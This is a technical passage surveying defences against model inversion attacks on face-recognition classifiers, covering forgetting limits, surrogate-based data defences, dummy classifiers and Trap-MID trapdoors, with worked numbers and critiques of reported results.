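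*CALoR* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a finite target to the genuine photographs instead. Its loss, $a\,p^b \log p$, is lowest at a confidence of $p = e^{-1/b}$, or 0.905 for $b = 10$, so an attacker who searches for a confidence of 1 overshoots the value that the real photographs are trained towards. This loss barely reduces the classifier's accuracy, but it gives little protection by itself. Added to the paper's other defence, a compressed final layer, it cut one strong attack's accuracy from 13% to 10% on small images and from 65% to 61% on larger ones.

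### Three ways to limit forgetting

**Replaying genuine data** means mixing the private photographs into every stage of fine-tuning with their correct labels:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the genuine loss from NetGuard's formula. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) treats training on old and new data together as an upper bound on what its method can achieve without the old data. A defender who still has the photographs should therefore start with this loss.

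Random replay rarely includes photographs of Anna, the protected identity, though. With 1,000 identities and 64 photographs per batch, she appears in about one batch in 16, while the reconstruction term pushes against her label in every batch. The defender should put several of her photographs into each batch, along with photographs of the people the classifier most often confuses with her.

**Matching the old model's outputs** preserves more than the top label. For each image, the defender records the original classifier's confidences $q_k$ and penalises the new classifier's confidences $p_k$ for departing from them:

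$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_k q'_k \log p'_k, \qquad q'_k = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

with $p'_k$ defined the same way. Li and Hoiem use $T = 2$, which gives the smaller confidences more weight. Anna's 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the new classifier also has to preserve the fact that this photograph looks more like Ben than like Carla.

The choice of images matters more here than the exact formula. Li and Hoiem match outputs on the new task's images because they assume the old ones are no longer available. For a decoy defence that would be self-defeating, because the new images are the reconstructions and decoys, whose outputs have to change. The defender should match outputs on private photographs, and possibly on public faces that resemble neither Anna nor Dora.

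*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) matches logits instead of confidences because the softmax discards information. A variant also uses the true labels. Matching logits helps a defender by fixing the scale of the logits, which attacks such as LOMMA use directly.

**Penalising changes to important weights** needs no old images during fine-tuning. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call their version elastic weight consolidation:

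$$L_{\text{EWC}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value before fine-tuning. Its importance, $F_i$, is the squared slope of $\log P(y \mid x)$ with respect to that weight, averaged over old images. If two weights with importances of 4 and 0.01 both move by 0.1, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.00005. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried an equal penalty on every weight, which slowed the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task.

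This method can overlook the protected person. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough to estimate the importances on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With 1,000 equally common identities, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of 200 images doesn't include Anna, and weights that matter only to her would then look unimportant. The defender can estimate the importances separately on her photographs and add the two sets together. But that penalises changes to the same weights that the reconstruction loss has to move, so the penalty and the defence may cancel each other out.

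Replay with extra photographs of Anna, plus output matching on everyone's photographs, is probably the best starting point for most defenders. The weight penalty makes the most sense for a company that must delete its photographs before fine-tuning, provided it computes the importances first.

### Setting the weights and deciding when to stop

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues explain why this needs a fixed procedure. Methods that maximise a loss have no natural stopping value, and their results depend heavily on the step size and the length of training. In their tests on image classifiers, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. With a small forget set and enough runs, a few will look successful by luck, so picking the best run after seeing the final scores gives only weak evidence that the method works.

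A defender can guard against this as follows:

1. Write down the limits before training. For example, Anna's own accuracy may fall by at most two points, average accuracy by half a point, and the false accept rate may not rise above a stated level.
2. Set aside genuine photographs and shadow reconstructions that the fine-tuning never uses, with one set for choosing the weights and another for the final test.
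3. Measure the size of each term's gradient at the start. Choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that neither the reconstruction term nor the decoy term exceeds the genuine loss.
4. Try a few values of $\omega$ and save the model at regular intervals.
5. Keep the earliest saved model that meets every limit and gives nearly all the held-out reconstructions a confidence below the chosen ceiling. If there is none, the settings have failed, and the limits should stay where they are.
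6. Run the final test once, and repeat the whole procedure for several protected identities.

For the third step, *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* similarly keeps the forgetting gradient no larger than the gradients from the remaining data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead takes smaller steps on the forget set. The comparison at the start is informative only for losses that push hardest on the logit at that point, as $-\log(1-p)$ does, because the push from $\log p$ can grow a hundredfold after the defender measures it.

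Cheng and colleagues automate part of the choice by adjusting the weight on the retained data during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\,\big(L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{retain}}^{0}\big)$$

$L_{\text{retain}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning and $\mu$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\mu$ is 10 and the retained loss rises from 0.17 to 0.22, the weight goes up by 0.5, and it keeps rising until the loss returns to its old level. They apply this rule only to data unlike the forget set, because the gradients on similar data conflict too sharply. They then repair performance on the similar data in a second stage, removing from each repair step any component that would change the other two losses. A defender could treat Anna's photographs the same way.

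That repair stage revealed a problem with step five. Cheng and colleagues first held the average loss on the forget set steady, but the network's accuracy on that set still climbed, because the loss on some images had fallen back to near zero while the loss on others rose to compensate. Similarly, a hundred reconstructions with an average loss of 3 might all have a confidence of 0.05, or half might be at 0.98 and the rest near 0.0025. In the second case the attacker still gets Anna's face. The defender should count the reconstructions above the ceiling instead of using the average loss.

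### Accuracy for the protected person

Average test accuracy barely changes when the classifier stops recognizing one person. If 1,000 equally frequent identities all start at 86% and Anna's accuracy falls to 0%, the average falls by 86/1,000, or 0.086 percentage points. On a test set of 3,000 photographs, the standard error of the average is about 0.63 points, seven times the size of the drop.

The fish experiment shows the same masking on a smaller scale. DELETE left the network unable to recognise other fish, yet its average accuracy over the 99 kinds of image it was meant to retain fell only from 85% to 79%. A reader who saw only the average would assume a moderate, evenly spread loss.

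So the defender has to report the protected class's own accuracy before and after fine-tuning, using enough photographs for the figures to be reliable. A classifier that recognises Anna only three times out of four has a 6% chance of getting all of 10 photographs right. With 30 photographs, that chance falls to about 0.02%. CelebA has only about 20 photographs per person on average, and some of those are needed for training. A company can take more photographs of its own employee, preferably at the door and in the light where the lock has to work.

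The other number to report is the false accept rate, the share of other people's photographs that the classifier accepts as Anna. Accuracy on Anna's own photographs can't reveal false accepts, since a classifier that labelled every face "Anna" would recognise her perfectly. The decoy loss pushes the classifier towards accepting other faces as Anna. The usual test set misses many of these errors because it contains only people from the training set, whereas the decoys come from outside it.

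The defender should therefore measure false accepts separately for colleagues, for strangers, and for genuine photographs of Dora and people who look like her. If the lock rejected 9,900 ordinary strangers but admitted all 100 of Dora's lookalikes, the overall false-accept rate would be only 1%.

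## Planting decoys through relabelled or synthetic training data

NetGuard adds decoys to a classifier that its owner has already trained. Decoys can also go into the training data beforehand, so the person in the photographs can supply them without access to the classifier. *Data-Centric Defense* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of protection. The method changes the photographs and labels that a person hands over, and whoever trains the classifier proceeds as usual. A co-author, Abhyankar (2023), describes the experiments in detail in *Data Centric Defenses for Privacy Attacks*.

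### Three changes to the data

Suppose Anna has 30 photographs of herself to give to the company. She first picks a surrogate class, meaning an unrelated person whose photographs will serve as decoys. If she picks Dora, she then makes three changes:

1. She adds 30 photographs of Dora, labelled "Anna".
2. She gives a small share of her own photographs, $\pi_1$, wrong labels drawn at random from the other people in the training set.
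3. She adds a faintly noisy copy of every photograph. The noisy copies of Dora all carry the label "Anna", but a share $\pi_2$ of the noisy copies of Anna carry random wrong labels.

The method has turned Anna's 30 photographs into 120 images, a fourfold increase in data. With $\pi_1 = 0.1$ and $\pi_2 = 0.5$, 3 clean and 15 noisy images of Anna have wrong labels, so 42 of her 60 images are labelled "Anna", compared with all 60 of Dora's.

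If the classifier can't tell clean images from noisy ones, it minimises its average cross-entropy by matching its confidences to those shares. It gives "Anna" a confidence of 0.70 for faces like Anna's and nearly 1 for faces like Dora's. For Anna's faces, the remaining 0.30 is spread over 999 other labels at about 0.0003 each, so her label still comes first by a wide margin and the classifier can still recognise her. But the attacker's loss is 0.36 at Anna's face and close to zero at Dora's. In the three-person lock, Ben and Carla would get 0.15 each, so the method works better for classifiers with many labels.

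### Why the search ends at the surrogate

Abhyankar uses the noisy copies both to raise the loss and to shape it. The loss should be flat around Dora because slight variations all have the same label, but it should rise steeply around Anna because a slight variation may have a different label.

A sketch with one dimension and invented numbers shows why this matters. Let the generator's input be a single number $x$ between 0 and 10, with Anna's face at 2 and Dora's at 7, and let the attacker's loss be the smaller of two curves:

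$$L(x) = \min\{\,0.36 + 12.5\,(x-2)^2,\;\; 0.05 + 0.1\,(x-7)^2\,\}$$

The first curve is a narrow valley around Anna and the second a wide valley around Dora. Their slopes are $25(x-2)$ and $0.2(x-7)$. An attacker who starts almost on top of Anna's face, at 2.10, and moves against the slope by 0.1 times its size takes these steps:

| Step | Position | Slope | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.50 | −0.25 |
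| 1 | 1.85 | −3.75 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 5.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 1.66 | −8.44 | +0.84 |
| 4 | 2.51 | −0.90 | +0.09 |
| 193 | 6.90 | −0.02 | +0.002 |

In Anna's narrow valley, each step overshoots the bottom and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side, so the search leaves the valley after four steps. In Dora's wide valley, each step covers 2% of the remaining distance, so the search slowly approaches Dora and stays there. A search with step size $\eta$ settles in a valley of curvature $c$ (the rate at which the slope changes) only if $\eta c$ is below 2. Here $\eta c$ is 2.5 for Anna's valley and 0.02 for Dora's.

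If the attacker takes smaller steps, at 0.01 times the slope, the same search settles on Anna's face. But her valley only runs from about 1.54 to 2.38, so a random start lands in it about 8% of the time, and that share would shrink quickly with more dimensions. The lowest loss in Anna's valley is 0.36, compared with 0.05 in Dora's, so an attacker who runs many searches and keeps the result with the lowest loss, as GMI does, will normally keep Dora.

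Abhyankar measured what each change contributes. The table shows a selection of the settings.

| Changes to the data | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | Test accuracy, protected class | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.25% | 79.20% |
| Surrogates only | – | – | 100.00% | 29.60% |
| Surrogates and mislabelled originals | 0.1 | – | 98.45% | 12.60% |
| Surrogates and mislabelled originals | 0.5 | – | 95.15% | 0.60% |
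| Surrogates and noisy copies | – | 0.5 | 98.55% | 11.80% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.5 | 98.99% | 0.30% |

With surrogates alone, nearly a third of the attacks still succeed. Mislabelling half of the originals prevents almost all of them, but lowers accuracy on the protected class by four points. The full combination protects slightly better, with almost no loss of accuracy.

These figures don't establish that curvature is responsible, because the noisy copies also lower the classifier's confidence in clean photographs that resemble them. A second experiment, on a traffic-sign classifier, has the same ambiguity. The attack's accuracy was 0.4% when the noise on the protected images was 0.003 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and 35.4% when it was 0.3. Copies very close to the originals should make the loss steeper, but they are also harder for the classifier to tell apart from the originals.

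Better evidence that width matters comes from BREP-MI, a label-only attack that searches for the middle of a person's region. It doesn't follow a slope, so overshooting can't explain a failure. It also doesn't use confidences, so a lower loss at the surrogate can't explain one. Abhyankar found that the defence cut the attack's accuracy from 83% to 0% on one face classifier and from 67% to 0% on another. If Dora's region is much wider than Anna's, a search for the middle of a wide region would end at Dora.

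### Results across attacks and datasets

Each cell gives the value without the defence, then with it. PPA and BREP-MI ran against six protected classes. The MIRROR test used a classifier covering only eight people, all protected, so it has a single accuracy figure.

| Attack and task | Test accuracy, all classes | Test accuracy, protected classes | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI, traffic signs | 98.34 → 95.89% | 99.20 → 93.74% | 76.13 → 0.00% |
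| PPA, CelebA faces | 88.42 → 88.05% | 84.37 → 81.88% | 90.40 → 1.00% |
| PPA, FaceScrub faces | 95.78 → 94.93% | 97.50 → 90.37% | 82.40 → 1.20% |
| PPA, dog breeds | 74.15 → 74.12% | 82.27 → 85.71% | 99.60 → 0.00% |
| BREP-MI, CelebA faces | 86.78 → 85.72% | 93.33 → 85.86% | 83.33 → 0.00% |
| MIRROR, eight faces | 99.99 → 96.88% | – | 100.00 → 0.00% |

The PPA results are the strongest evidence, because that attack works well even when its generator was trained on quite different photographs. NetGuard leaves open whether a defender needs to generate decoys with a shadow attack. The PPA results suggest this may be unnecessary, since Data-Centric Defense uses real photographs of the surrogate and the reconstructions still looked like the surrogate.

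Chen and colleagues reported face reconstruction rates of at most 1% in their 2023 workshop paper and at most 5% in the 2024 journal version. Both versions report a 2% loss in classification accuracy. Accuracy on the protected people can fall further, and it dropped by about seven points on FaceScrub and in the BREP-MI test above.

On three other CelebA networks, it rose by 6.67 points on one, stayed the same on another and fell by 13.33 points on the third. All the underlying percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they were calculated from very few test photographs. Neither the gain nor the loss is therefore strong evidence of an effect.

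Abhyankar also compares the method with differential privacy. With differential privacy, PPA on CelebA had an attack accuracy of 14%, and the classifier recognised the six attacked people only 7% of the time. Data-Centric Defense does far better on both measures, but the comparison is uneven because differential privacy restricts what the classifier learns about everyone, while Data-Centric Defense protects six people. The evaluation also omits the LOMMA and PLG-MI attacks. Liu and Chen could not run those tests because they had no code for this method either.

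### Choosing a surrogate

As with NetGuard's decoys, surrogates work best when they look unlike the protected person. Abhyankar tested pairs of CelebA identities that either matched or differed in both sex and hair colour. For a black-haired man, a surrogate who differed in both lowered attack accuracy from 97% to 0%, while one who matched in both lowered it to 6%. For a black-haired woman, attack accuracy was 5% with a surrogate who differed in both and 48% with one who matched, so a poor choice can lose about half of the protection.

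Copying a single surrogate photograph as often as necessary left an attack accuracy of 18% to 22.5%, depending on the photograph's quality. Repeating five different photographs left 0.8%, and using a different photograph every time left 4.5%. Abhyankar concludes that diversity helps, but the results show a benefit only in going from one photograph to five, so Anna could probably manage with a handful of pictures of Dora.

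### Protection without the trainer's help

Most defences depend on whoever trains the model. Chen and colleagues present Data-Centric Defense as a way for individuals to control their own risk, and cite a Cisco survey in which only a minority of people actively sought privacy protection. If few people want protection, a method that places the burden only on those few is reasonable. In a training set of 1,000 people with the same number of photos of each, protecting six people adds 1.8% to the set and protecting 100 adds 30%. Protecting everyone would quadruple the set and require surrogates for all 1,000 people, which is why Liu and Chen regard the method as limited to a small number of classes.

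The claim of independence is only partly true, though, because Anna needs control over labels, even if she doesn't need to know the network's architecture or alter its training. She has to submit Dora's face under her own name and her own face under the names of colleagues. She can do neither if the company photographs its employees itself, or collects and labels pictures from the web. *Redactor*, another defence that individuals apply to their own data, assumes that they may control neither the labelling nor the training. It dilutes what a model can learn about a person by adding disinformation.

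Anna must also trust the trainer not to remove any of her images. Abhyankar acknowledges that a malicious trainer could spot and remove surrogates that look unlike the protected person. An honest trainer might well remove them too during routine data cleaning, because a folder in which half the pictures show a different woman looks like a mistake. The surrogates that protect best are also the easiest to notice. The trainer still receives Anna's genuine photographs, so the scheme protects her only from people who obtain the finished model.

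The company also has reason to be wary. As with NetGuard, the lock may open for Dora, but here the company can't tell whether Anna chose Dora for privacy or to give her access.

### A dummy classifier beside the real one

Kotsuji and Nakamura, in *Defense Against Model Inversion Attacks Using a Dummy Recognition Model* (2025), avoid tampering with anyone's photographs. They leave the real classifier untouched and release it joined to a second one, which they build as follows:

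1. Train a GAN on the private photographs.
2. Draw one random vector for each label and generate a face from it, so that "Anna", "Ben" and "Carla" each get an artificial face.
3. Shift each vector slightly, many times over, to produce near-copies of that face.
4. Train the dummy classifier on these images alone, with ordinary cross-entropy, to assign every cluster of near-copies to its label.

The released model feeds each image to both classifiers and averages their confidences:

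$$P_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) = \alpha\, P_{\text{real}}(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{dummy}}(y \mid x)$$

The dummy should produce very high confidence for its artificial faces and about $1/n$ for each of the $n$ labels on any other image. Kotsuji and Nakamura used 2,141 labels and settled on $\alpha = 0.25$. Suppose the real classifier gives a photograph of Anna a confidence of 0.90 for her label and 0.05 for Ben's. The dummy adds the same tiny amount to both, and the released confidences are about 0.225 and 0.013, which leaves Anna's label ranked first.

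When an attacker searches for "Anna", even a perfect likeness of her scores only about 0.25, because the real classifier contributes a quarter of the total. The dummy gives her artificial face 0.99, which brings its total to about 0.74, so the search should end at that face. Genuine users now score far below the decoys, so a lock that opens only above a confidence of 0.9 would reject everybody until its owner lowered the threshold.

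Kotsuji and Nakamura tested this on VGGFace2 with 40 training photographs per person. The attack, from Khosravy and colleagues (2022), searches for the generator input that gives the lowest identity loss, here using a generator trained on CelebA. It made three attempts at each of 27 people. An attempt succeeded if a separate evaluation classifier ranked the right person in its top five, a looser standard than ordinary attack accuracy. The success rate fell from about 80% for the real classifier alone to at most 27% at $\alpha = 0.25$, while test accuracy, originally 95.8%, stayed above 95%.

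This is a real reduction, but 27% is still far from safe, since random guessing among the evaluator's 2,167 people would succeed 0.2% of the time. For three of the ten people whose reconstructions Kotsuji and Nakamura show, the results still closely resembled the real face even at $\alpha = 0.2$. They suspect the cause is their GAN, whose FID of 114 indicates poor images. An attacker's search among natural faces tends to avoid a distorted decoy. Better images might help, but Kotsuji and Nakamura also warn that a dummy trained on very realistic faces could start to respond to real ones.

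The accuracy result is also tentative. It rests on 270 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, and Kotsuji and Nakamura chose $\alpha$ after trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the same 27 people. They report that 0.25 was the lowest value that kept accuracy high. If the dummy gave every label the same confidence for genuine faces, any $\alpha$ above zero would leave the ranking unchanged, so the dummy must favour some labels. Its training doesn't discourage this, because its loss includes no genuine photographs.

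### Who acts, and whom they have to trust

The company can do all the work of adding a dummy model after training, without asking its employees for anything, and every label gets a decoy at once. NetGuard also depends on the model's owner but protects one person at a time. With the dummy model, the employees have to trust the company to build it properly and to train a GAN on their photographs without creating another source of leaks. A decoy for Anna that looked like Carla would expose Carla's face under Anna's name.

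The company has to rely on attackers not taking the released model apart. Kotsuji and Nakamura let the attacker use gradients through the whole model but assume that the attacker doesn't know what each branch does. Someone who has copied the weights from a door lock can see that the model averages the outputs of two complete classifiers. They could test both on public face photographs to find the dummy, which should give almost equal confidence to every label, and then run an ordinary inversion attack on the other.

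The dummy model is therefore a better fit for a classifier behind a web interface, where outsiders see only the averaged confidences. Data-Centric Defense trains the same weights on Anna's and Dora's photographs, so there is no separate branch to remove. This is a substantial advantage for a model that people can copy, provided the trainer kept the surrogates in.

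## Planting trapdoors for every identity

In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen train a classifier to label any image "Anna" if it carries a certain faint pattern, whoever the image shows. This pattern is Anna's trigger. Blending it into an image makes a trapdoor, a decoy meant to end the attacker's search before it reaches her face. Ben, Carla and everyone else each get their own trigger, so the method protects all labels at once. The defender blends the triggers into photographs already in the training set and doesn't need a public dataset, a shadow attack or Dora. The trapdoors are in the same weights as the rest of the classifier, so an attacker can't remove them as they could remove Kotsuji and Nakamura's dummy model.

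The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a classifier's training so that a hidden pattern later changes its predictions. In 2020, Shan and colleagues used trapdoors as a defence, to catch images subtly altered to fool a classifier. Liu and Chen found that such trapdoors did little against the strongest inversion attack, and much of their design is meant to fix this.

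### Blending a trigger into a photograph

The trigger for label $y$ is an image $k_y$ of the same size as the photographs, and the defender mixes a little of it into a photograph $x$:

$$\Pi_y(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k_y$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ is 0.02 in the main experiments. Suppose a pixel in a photograph of Ben has brightness $x = 0.60$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and Anna's trigger has the value $k = 0.90$ at that point. The blended pixel is 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.606. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, it rises from 153 to about 154.5. The change is always $\alpha(k-x)$, so no pixel can change by more than 0.02, or about five levels.

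A person would not notice this, but a network can add up the evidence from the whole image. Each photograph is 64 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. For a rough calculation, we can assume the trigger is random noise, with every value equally likely between 0 and 1. We can then subtract the photograph's average brightness from each of its numbers, multiply each result by the matching trigger value minus 0.5, and add up the products. For an ordinary photograph whose pixels typically differ from the average by 0.25, the sum usually lies within about 8 of zero. Blending in the trigger adds about 20, which is enough to stand out.

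The calculation works only if the pattern stays lined up with the image. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees, or cropping and enlarging it, would misalign the two. An attacker's search may apply such changes at random, as PPA does, so the classifier has to learn to detect the trigger despite them.

### Training the classifier and hiding the triggers

The classifier's training loss has two parts:

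$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y)\big] + \beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(T(\Pi_{y'}(x))),\, y')\big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $T$ randomly crops, flips or rotates the image. The first part of the loss is ordinary training on photographs with their correct labels. For the second part, the defender draws a random label $y'$ for each photograph, blends in that label's trigger and treats $y'$ as the correct answer. The second part has weight $\beta$, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. If the classifier's confidence is 0.84 in the correct label of a genuine photograph and 0.97 in $y'$ for a triggered one, the losses are 0.17 and 0.03, and the total is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.14.

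Unlike NetGuard's loss, this one has no minus sign. Neither part can fall below zero, so training can't push the loss down without limit, as it can when maximising cross-entropy. But nothing in the loss lowers the classifier's confidence in a good likeness of Anna, so an attacker who reaches her face will still get a high score. The protection depends on the attacker's search reaching a trigger first.

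The two parts still compete. A photograph of Ben must get the label "Ben", and the same photograph with Anna's trigger must get the label "Anna", even though no pixel differs by more than 0.02. The classifier therefore has to become very sensitive to faint patterns, which is also a security weakness.

Random triggers look like faint static, and this is a problem because many attacks penalise images that look unnatural. Liu and Chen therefore train a discriminator, $D$, to tell triggered photographs from untouched ones, much as the attacker's GAN does with generated images. They then adjust the triggers to lower

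$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(\Pi_y(x)) + \text{CE}(f_\theta(T(\Pi_y(x))),\, y)\big]$$

where $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a photograph is untouched. The first term falls when the discriminator mistakes a triggered photograph for an untouched one. The second keeps the trigger easy for the classifier to recognise, since a trigger that nothing can detect would be useless.

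Every batch of 64 photographs leads to three updates:

1. The discriminator takes a step towards separating triggered photographs from untouched ones.
2. Each entry of the triggers in use moves up or down by 0.01, whichever lowers the trigger loss, and stays between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.02$, this changes a triggered photograph by only 0.0002 per pixel.
3. The classifier takes a step on the two-part loss.

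With 27,018 training photographs and 1,000 labels, each trigger appears in about 27 photographs per pass through the data, or about 1,350 over the 50 passes that Liu and Chen use. Training took 75 minutes, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier. The extra hour, equivalent to about 200 ordinary passes, covers all 1,000 identities. NetGuard's shadow attacks would take about fifty times as much computation to cover the same number.

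### When a trapdoor is the likelier target

Liu and Chen support the design with a theorem about two properties of a trapdoor. The first, effectiveness, builds on Zhang and colleagues' measure of predictive power, the average rise in log-confidence. For genuine photographs of the person with label $y$, it is

$$U_f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p(X \mid y)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid X) - \log p_f(y)\big]$$

where $p_f(y)$ is the classifier's confidence in $y$ with no photograph to go on. The same quantity for photographs of anybody at all, with the trigger for $y$ blended in, is

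$$T_f(y, \Pi_y) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p(X)}\big[\log p_f(y \mid \Pi_y(X)) - \log p_f(y)\big]$$

A trapdoor is **$(\delta, y)$-effective** if $T_f(y, \Pi_y) - U_f(y) \geq \delta$. The $\log p_f(y)$ terms cancel, so $\delta$ compares the average log-confidence for triggered photographs with that for genuine ones. If every genuine photograph of Anna had a confidence of 0.84 and every triggered photograph 0.97, $\delta$ could be as high as −0.03 + 0.17 = 0.14. In an undefended classifier, the trigger has no effect, so a random face with the trigger might get a confidence of 0.001 for "Anna", and $\delta$ would be about −6.7.

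The second property is naturalness. A trapdoor is **$\epsilon$-natural** if

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(X) \,\|\, p(\Pi(X))\big) \leq \epsilon$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when triggered photographs have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so a small $\epsilon$ means the trapdoor is natural.

The theorem says that if the trapdoors for all labels are $(\delta, y)$-effective and $\epsilon$-natural, then

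$$\mathbb{E}_{Y}\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X) \mid Y)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\log p_f(X \mid Y)\big] + (\delta - \epsilon)$$

Here $p_f(x \mid y)$ is how probable an image $x$ is, according to the classifier, given that the label is $y$. An attacker who wants Anna's face is looking for an image that makes this large. Bayes' rule splits its logarithm into three terms:

$$\log p_f(x \mid y) = \log p_f(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p_f(y)$$

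The first term is the classifier's log-confidence in the label, the second measures how natural the image is, and the third doesn't depend on the image. On average, a triggered photograph scores at least $\delta$ higher than a genuine one on the first term and at most $\epsilon$ lower on the second, so its total is at least $\delta - \epsilon$ higher.

The attacker wants an image that looks like a real photograph and that the classifier confidently labels "Anna". A face with her trigger looks slightly less natural than an untouched photograph, but the classifier labels it "Anna" with more confidence. When the gain in confidence is larger than the loss in naturalness, the triggered face meets these two criteria better, even though it shows somebody else.

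The margin is thin because $\delta$ can't exceed the classifier's average loss on genuine photographs. Confidence is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. In the example the average loss is 0.17, so the theorem wouldn't support a trapdoor with an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, however well the classifier had learned it. The more confident a classifier is about real photographs, the better the defender has to hide the triggers.

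Liu and Chen say they don't guarantee that an attack will always be misled. The theorem compares averages, while an attack looks for a single image with a very good score, and Anna's best likeness may score higher than the triggered images the search finds. The theorem also averages over all labels, so the comparison could be less favourable for Anna if her photographs are more typical than other people's. A triggered image can only mislead an attacker whose generator can produce it.

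The naturalness condition is loose too. A Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how probable the same image is under two distributions, whereas the proof compares how probable a photograph is before and after blending, and the two can differ. The proof's version is more relevant to an attacker who penalises unnatural images, but Liu and Chen don't measure either, so we don't know whether their trained triggers satisfy $\delta > \epsilon$. The theorem is better read as a reason to make triggers easy to learn and hard to see than as evidence that the defence works.

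### Results on 1,000 identities

Liu and Chen trained VGG-16, an older and fairly simple image network, on the 1,000 CelebA identities with the most photographs. They gave the attacker 30,000 CelebA photographs of other people, which favours the attack because these closely match the training data. To measure how much the results varied by chance, they trained five classifiers with different random seeds and attacked each one, making five reconstructions per identity. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five classifiers.

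| Attack | Attack accuracy, no defence | Attack accuracy, Trap-MID | Nearest-neighbour distance, no defence | Nearest-neighbour distance, Trap-MID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.29 ± 0.63% | 0.24 ± 0.19% | 1,798 ± 4 | 2,411 ± 81 |
| KED-MI | 56.46 ± 2.56% | 9.24 ± 9.36% | 1,405 ± 12 | 2,056 ± 312 |
| PLG-MI | 95.81 ± 1.63% | 6.23 ± 5.60% | 1,174 ± 32 | 2,056 ± 148 |

These results are from 2024, and stronger tests followed. Smith and colleagues, for instance, more than doubled another attack's accuracy against Trap-MID on one dataset.

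Trap-MID lowered test accuracy from 86.21% to 81.37%. This means about a third more mistakes on genuine photographs, which people at a door would notice. It also reduced the share of people PLG-MI could recover from nearly all to about one in sixteen. Against three earlier defences in the same comparison, PLG-MI's accuracy was still about 89% or higher, and two of those defences had lower test accuracy than Trap-MID.

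PLG-MI is a much stronger attack than KED-MI on an undefended classifier, but it did slightly worse here. Liu and Chen think this is because PLG-MI's generator treats each label separately, so it learns each label's trigger more easily. Some of the reconstructions they show have a different skin tone, hairstyle or sex from the real person, but the faces still look realistic, so an attacker would have little reason to suspect a defence.

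They also report large increases in FID, but these add little evidence. They compute FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier accepts, which for GMI means 0.24% of 5,000 images per classifier, or about a dozen.

The spread between seeds is more serious. For KED-MI it is larger than the mean, and with only five runs the standard error of that mean is about four points. In the worst runs, KED-MI reached 23.80% accuracy and PLG-MI 15.72%. Even these figures were lower than the same attack's accuracy against any earlier defence on that defence's best seed, so the comparison between methods still holds. But a company trains only one classifier, so its protection depends on the seed it gets. Liu and Chen attribute the spread to the random starting values of the triggers. A company could train several classifiers, attack them all and keep the best, but this would bring back the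 shadow attacks that the method was supposed to avoid.

Results on two other networks were at least as good, though each comes from a single classifier. PLG-MI's accuracy fell from 99.62% to 4.80% on Face.evoLVe, a network designed for faces, and from 99.34% to 3.56% on ResNet-152. The classifiers' test accuracy fell by 2.5 and 3.9 points, respectively. When the attacker used FFHQ portraits instead of CelebA photographs, PLG-MI's accuracy was 0.86% against the defended VGG-16, compared with 89.22% against an undefended one.

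The trapdoors also stopped BREP-MI, the label-only attack, which generates random faces until the classifier gives one the chosen label, then refines that face. It found a starting face for all 1,000 identities within 553 rounds on an undefended classifier, but for only 942 after 820,000 rounds on a defended one. Liu and Chen then tested the attack on just 300 identities for which it had found a starting face, and its accuracy still dropped from 65% to zero.

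### Did the attacks really find the triggers?

Low attack accuracy doesn't show why an attack failed, so Liu and Chen ran two further analyses to check that the trapdoors were responsible.

The first test used 30,000 random images from PLG-MI's generator after it had trained against each classifier. It matched each image to the most similar real photograph, using the evaluation classifier's features, from either the attacker's public set or the private set, which are almost the same size. With no defence, 23.39% of the generated images were closer to a public photograph than a private one, so the generator had moved much closer to the private faces. With Trap-MID, the share was 70.33%, close to the 73.50% for a generator that had never had any contact with the classifier, so PLG-MI's generator had learned very little about the private faces.

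This measure describes the generator before the attacker searches for a particular person, and a search could still find a likeness that random draws seldom produce. The 70.33% varied by only 0.40 points between seeds, while attack accuracy varied by 5.60, so the measure doesn't seem to capture why some seeds leak more than others.

In the second analysis, Liu and Chen looked for the triggers themselves. They blended each label's trigger into many photographs and averaged the defended classifier's internal features to get a "signature" for that trigger. They measured the angle between an image's features and the signature for its predicted label, and flagged the image if the angle was small. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of genuine photographs.

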